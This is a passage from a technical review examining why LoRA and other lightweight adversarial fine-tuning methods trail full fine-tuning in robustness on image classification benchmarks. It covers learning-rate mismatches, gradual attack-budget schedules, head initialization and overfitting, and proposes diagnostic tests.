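The clearest failures are some of the runs by Hua and colleagues on Caltech256. With a standard backbone, LoRA reached a clean accuracy of 1.01% on ViT-B and 0.29% on Swin-B. Random guessing among the 257 classes would give about 0.4%. Bias tuning on Swin-B scored 1.44% both with and without an attack, and LoRA on CLIP scored 4.86% in both cases. A network that gives every image the same label would also score the same with and without an attack.

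Higher scores than these were possible. With B = 0, LoRA is the pretrained network with a new head, so on ViT-B it could have matched the 53.80% clean accuracy of linear probing. Under attack, LoRA scored 1.07%, less than the 4.86% a constant answer would apparently score. Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA from standard backbones on datasets with 100, 200 and 1,000 classes without a collapse, so a large number of classes is not enough to cause one.

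Hua and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by grid search, with four values of each. If they searched the whole grid for the collapsed cases, all 16 combinations must have done badly. That would suggest the cause was something the grid held fixed, such as attacking at the full budget from the first step. The range of learning rates may also have been too narrow. In their experiments on robust backbones, the best base learning rate for LoRA was the highest value tried (0.05) on CIFAR-100 and the lowest (0.001) on Caltech256.

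### Why the learning rates are hard to compare

For LoRA, Hua and colleagues tried base learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05, while Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 5, which is at least 100 times larger. These rates can't be compared directly because the two groups used different optimisers. Yuan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Hua and colleagues used AdamW, which also divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate itself.

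Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of 0.0001. SGD at a learning rate of 5 moves it by 0.0005 per step, and AdamW at a rate of 0.01 moves it by about 0.01, which is 20 times as far. If the gradient is 0.01, SGD moves it by 0.05 and AdamW still moves it by about 0.01. The size of the gradients therefore determines which optimiser takes larger steps. Hua and colleagues also scale their base learning rate with the batch size.

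Even with one optimiser, the same rate has different effects on LoRA and on full fine-tuning. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, and take LoRA's scaling factor α/r to be 1. Because B starts at zero, only B moves in the first SGD step, and the layer's effective weights change by

−η · G · AᵀA

where η is the learning rate. Full fine-tuning would change them by −ηG. If A has rank 32 and random entries of variance 1/768, AᵀA averages 32/768 times the identity matrix, so LoRA's first step is on average 24 times smaller. The exact factor depends on how A starts and on the scaling, and it changes as B grows. Yuan and colleagues compensated with a rate 50 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning (5 against 0.1).

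Wang and colleagues, whose sparse method trains selected weights of the original network, state a single SGD learning rate of 0.04. If they used it for every method, their LoRA runs may have had too little training. On TinyImageNet, their LoRA has 55.53% clean accuracy and 6.71% accuracy under PGD-20, while the LoRA of Yuan and colleagues has 45.12% and 19.79%. Too little training could explain this difference, because a network that stays closer to its clean-trained starting point should have higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. The two groups' different image sizes could also contribute.

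A single learning rate would also favour the sparse method over LoRA, because each selected weight takes a full-sized step. It would favour some selections of weights over others. Wang and colleagues trained four networks on the same schedule, updating a different 5% of the weights in each. On CIFAR-10, the network with randomly chosen weights reached 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% accuracy under PGD-20, while the one using the weights that receive the largest adversarial gradients reached 82.55% and 44.41%.

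They take this as evidence that the selected weights are specific to robustness, but the randomly selected weights may have been trained too little. A small SGD step lowers the loss by about the learning rate η times the sum of the squared gradients of the weights it changes. The top 5% of weights carry 67.7% of the total gradient size and at least as large a share of the squares, while a random 5% would carry about 5% of each. At the same learning rate, the random selection would therefore learn at least 13 times more slowly at first. Training it at higher learning rates would be an easy way to check whether this explains its poor score.

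The sparse results show that good small updates exist. When Wang and colleagues trained only 1% of the weights, the network scored 40.82% under AutoAttack, close to full fine-tuning's 41.16% and above LoRA's 38.63%. However, LoRA cannot generally reproduce a sparse update, so this does not prove that training failed to find the best LoRA update.

A badly chosen learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the gap of about 3 points on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues tuned AdamW, and Yuan and colleagues used SGD at a very high rate, but both found almost the same gap. Both could have missed a better LoRA solution, but they would have had to miss it by similar amounts.

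### Raising the attack budget gradually

The strongest evidence that training itself can fail comes from experiments in which no weights were frozen. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned six standard backbones: ViT-Base, Swin-Base, ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50 and two versions of CLIP. The datasets were Caltech256 and four collections of closely related classes (aircraft variants, car models, bird species and dog breeds).

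They call it "suboptimal transfer" when clean accuracy falls well below what the same backbone reaches in ordinary fine-tuning. In their tests of ViT and Swin, training at a budget of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and training at 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. In the worst cases, clean accuracy stayed below 5%, so the network had barely learned the task.

The failed runs start learning late. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In 50-epoch runs at 4/255, validation accuracy did not pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation magnitude above 0.9. A hard task could cause both, so the correlation alone does not show that the delay lowers accuracy.

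To test a remedy, Ngnawé and colleagues changed the budget during training. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

- zero before epoch T₁
- ε_g · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) between T₁ and T₂
- ε_g from T₂ onwards.

With T₁ set to 12, T₂ set to 37 and a target of 8/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The attack budget then rises to about 2.6/255 at epoch 20 and stays at the full 8/255 for the last 13 epochs. This lets the network learn the task before it has to resist strong attacks.

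The table averages the results over the six backbones. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 10-step APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Fixed at 4/255 | Gradual, to 4/255 | Fixed at 8/255 | Gradual, to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37 / 3.47 | 69.23 / 29.82 | 2.58 / 1.77 | 64.83 / 20.52 |
| Cars | 25.73 / 14.22 | 82.43 / 45.33 | 4.65 / 2.50 | 77.25 / 28.45 |
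| Birds | 47.24 / 23.56 | 77.39 / 34.60 | 19.45 / 5.26 | 70.16 / 17.44 |
| Dogs | 46.00 / 18.82 | 70.82 / 21.50 | 19.95 / 5.66 | 59.02 / 8.59 |
| Caltech256 | 65.42 / 43.00 | 81.02 / 48.93 | 50.37 / 25.67 | 75.48 / 33.55 |

Both schedules train every weight of the same network, so the best robust accuracy it could reach is the same under both, and the whole difference between them comes from how far training falls short of that. In the most extreme case, changing the schedule raised the robust accuracy of a CLIP ConvNeXt trained on the cars dataset at 8/255 from 1.1% to 55.2%. The gains also held under AutoAttack in the four cases tested, all with Swin. In one of these, on the aircraft dataset at 8/255, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 21.5%.

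The gradual schedule improved clean accuracy in all 60 comparisons, but the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 at 4/255 and 3 of the 30 at 8/255. The fixed baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Ngnawé and colleagues spent only 30 minutes per case searching for its learning rate and judged the results by clean accuracy. With ViT-B on Caltech256 at 8/255, their fixed run scored 19.52% under attack and their gradual run 26.89%. Hua and colleagues got 25.91% with a fixed budget, though they used a different checkpoint and a slightly different attack. On that dataset, tuning the fixed run better might have achieved most of the gradual schedule's gain in robustness, but not its gain in clean accuracy.

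The perturbation budget has to increase gradually. With Swin on the cars dataset and a target of 4/255, switching directly from clean images to the full budget at epoch 12 left the network with 1.9% clean accuracy. Raising the budget between epochs 12 and 37 gave 84.7% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy, and raising it between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% and 48.6%. The default schedule was therefore not the best for robustness, and the two gradual runs differ by more than LoRA's usual gap on CIFAR-10.

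Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two schedules reach different local minima. At the start, the changes that lower the clean loss raise the adversarial loss. In one example, fixed-budget training made little progress on either loss for about 20 epochs. The gradual schedule first lowered the clean loss, then the adversarial loss, without raising the clean loss much again.

A gradual schedule does not replace a robust backbone. On Caltech256 at 4/255, a standard ViT-Base with the gradual schedule reached 78.73% clean accuracy, close to the 78.67% of a robust ViT-Base trained at a fixed budget. But its robust accuracy was only 41.69%, compared with 57.73% for the robust ViT-Base. Since both networks could reach the same weights, this 16-point difference is also a shortfall.

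Ngnawé and colleagues did not test any lightweight method and left LoRA for future work. A gradual schedule might narrow or widen the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, depending on which it helps more.

### Low-rank training of CLIP

One small study suggests that easier attacks early in training help LoRA too. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) adapted CLIP to new tasks with only four training images per class. When trained against a fixed-strength PGD attack, LoRA on a ViT-B/16 collapsed to 4.80% clean accuracy on photographs of pets and 1.14% on UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions. LoRA trained on clean images reached about 80% on both, so the collapse was not due to a lack of capacity for the tasks.

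Umrajkar's alternative keeps the perturbation budget constant but initially stops each attack early. For an attacked image x′ made from x, it calculates

c(x′) = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x′. The first term is the largest increase in loss that any perturbation within the budget could produce if the loss were linear, and the second is the part that the current perturbation already achieves. The attack stops once c falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.1 and drops steadily to zero, so the attacks become more thorough as training goes on.

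With this curriculum, LoRA reached 81.98% clean accuracy and 44.45% under PGD on the pets dataset, and 71.85% and 37.75% on UCF101. The collapsed runs had scored about 3% and 1% under attack. LoRA could therefore do far better on the same frozen backbone than it did when trained against the fixed attack.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum, because Umrajkar also added a loss term that keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar. The test budget is also uncertain. The main comparison lists it as 8/255, but its scores match those listed for 2/255 in a second experiment, where the scores at 8/255 are 27.45% and 26.38%. Even the scores at 8/255 are well above chance, but the study used no attack stronger than PGD and did not include full fine-tuning.

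*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) reports larger gains. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, applies LoRA to every weight matrix in CLIP's image and text encoders and alternates between updating the perturbation and the LoRA matrices A and B. With 16 images per class and ten attack steps per weight update, a ViT-B/16 reached 67.00% clean accuracy and 57.56% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet. Ordinary LoRA reached 73.41% clean accuracy but only 5.51% under PGD. On photographs of food, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.45% to 62.17%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

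These results suggest that low-rank updates can add a lot of robustness to a standard backbone, but the PGD scores are probably too high. With four images per class, the pets model scored 71.70% under the single-step FGSM attack and 82.02% under PGD. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same perturbation budget, so either it was poorly tuned or its budget was smaller. Ghiasvand and colleagues compare their method with other lightweight methods but not with full adversarial fine-tuning, so the results don't measure the robustness gap between lightweight and full fine-tuning.

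They also prove that the method converges, but only to a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero. Such a point can be a poor local minimum or a collapsed network. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, with a single smooth peak. This is not generally true of neural networks.

One step of the proof may explain why LoRA is hard to tune. The bound on how quickly the gradient for A can change grows with the square of the size of B. If B doubles in size, the largest learning rate guaranteed to be safe for A falls to a quarter. A rate that suits the start of training, when B is zero, may therefore be too high later.

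### The starting point of the head

With a robust backbone, a poor starting point for the head can leave fine-tuning far below the robustness it could reach. Hua and colleagues address this with Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), which starts from the head that adversarial linear probing produces. RoLI doesn't change which parameters are trainable, so it cannot change the maximum robustness they can achieve.

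The effect is largest on Stanford Dogs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a robust Swin-B scored 73.5% after adversarial linear probing, but only 42.5% after full fine-tuning and 63.3% after LoRA, both from a random head. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could both have left the backbone unchanged and used the linear probe's head, so they scored at least 31 and 10 points below what they could have reached. With RoLI, they scored 73.5% and 74.3%.

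Starting from a head trained on clean images gives part of RoLI's benefit. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning of the same backbone scored 49.13% under PGD-10 when it started from a random head, 52.85% from a clean-trained head and 55.42% with RoLI.

The starting values of A and B also matter. Hua and colleagues write that they set both to zero for RoLI. If they did, LoRA could not learn at all, because the gradient for B is proportional to A and the gradient for A is proportional to B. But on CIFAR-10, LoRA scored 58.62% under PGD-10 and linear probing scored 37.30%, so LoRA must have learned something, and at least one of the matrices probably did not start at zero. On Caltech256, however, the two scores are almost identical, at 54.50% and 54.47%.

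RoLI helps a standard backbone very little, because adversarial linear probing on standard features gives almost no robustness. The gradual schedule may partly substitute for RoLI, since it trains the head and the backbone on clean images for the first 12 epochs, before introducing any attack.

### Overfitting to attacked images

Training for too long can also cause a shortfall. In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robustness on new images gets worse. Training only a few parameters does not prevent this. Hua and colleagues saw it when they adversarially trained adapters on Stanford Dogs, starting from a randomly initialized head. Starting from RoLI allowed a lower learning rate, and the validation loss then kept falling. In their main experiments, they limited overfitting by keeping the model from the epoch with the best validation score.

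Overfitting can make the robustness gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning look too large if it harms LoRA more, or too small if it harms full fine-tuning more. Wang and colleagues attribute their sparse method's small lead over full fine-tuning on ViT-B to less overfitting, but their comparison of test scores does not establish this. Ngnawé and colleagues found negligible overfitting in their 50-epoch runs.

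### Telling a shortfall from a ceiling

Four tests would help to separate the two, but researchers have run them only in part.

| Test | What the studies above have done |
|---|---|
| Measure robust accuracy on the training images | They compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on test images. Hua and colleagues also plot losses for one adapter. |
| Train for longer | They train LoRA for one fixed length on each dataset. |
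| Try several learning rates and attack schedules | Hua and colleagues searched learning rates. Ngnawé and colleagues varied the schedule for full fine-tuning, and Umrajkar varied the attack for LoRA. |
| Cut the weight change from full fine-tuning down to rank r and attack the result | None of them did this. |

Robust accuracy on the training images would show whether LoRA is overfitting. If LoRA matched full fine-tuning on attacked training images but did worse on new ones, it would be generalising poorly. If it did worse on the training images too, either it could not fit them or training had failed to find a fit, and the other tests would be needed to tell which.

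Training for longer or on a different schedule can show that the original training was inadequate, but a lack of improvement would not prove that robustness has reached its limit. Explaining the gap between lightweight and full fine-tuning would also require giving full fine-tuning the same extra training and tuning. A fair comparison would train both methods with a fixed perturbation budget and with one that rises gradually, tune the learning rate separately in all four cases, and measure robustness under AutoAttack.

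The fourth test does not require a search for a good training recipe. It would keep the rank-r change only in the matrices that LoRA covers, keep the new weights of the head, and return all other weights to their pretrained values. LoRA of rank r could represent the resulting network exactly. If that network were more robust than the one LoRA training had found, then training would have fallen short of the robustness LoRA could reach at that rank by at least the difference.

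A poor score would prove much less, because the best rank-r update for robustness need not resemble the full update. The truncated update could still be used to initialize A and B for further adversarial training. If LoRA then matched the robustness of full fine-tuning, its low rank would not be what limits it. If it fell short from several starting points with well-tuned learning rates, a limit due to low rank would be more likely, though not certain.
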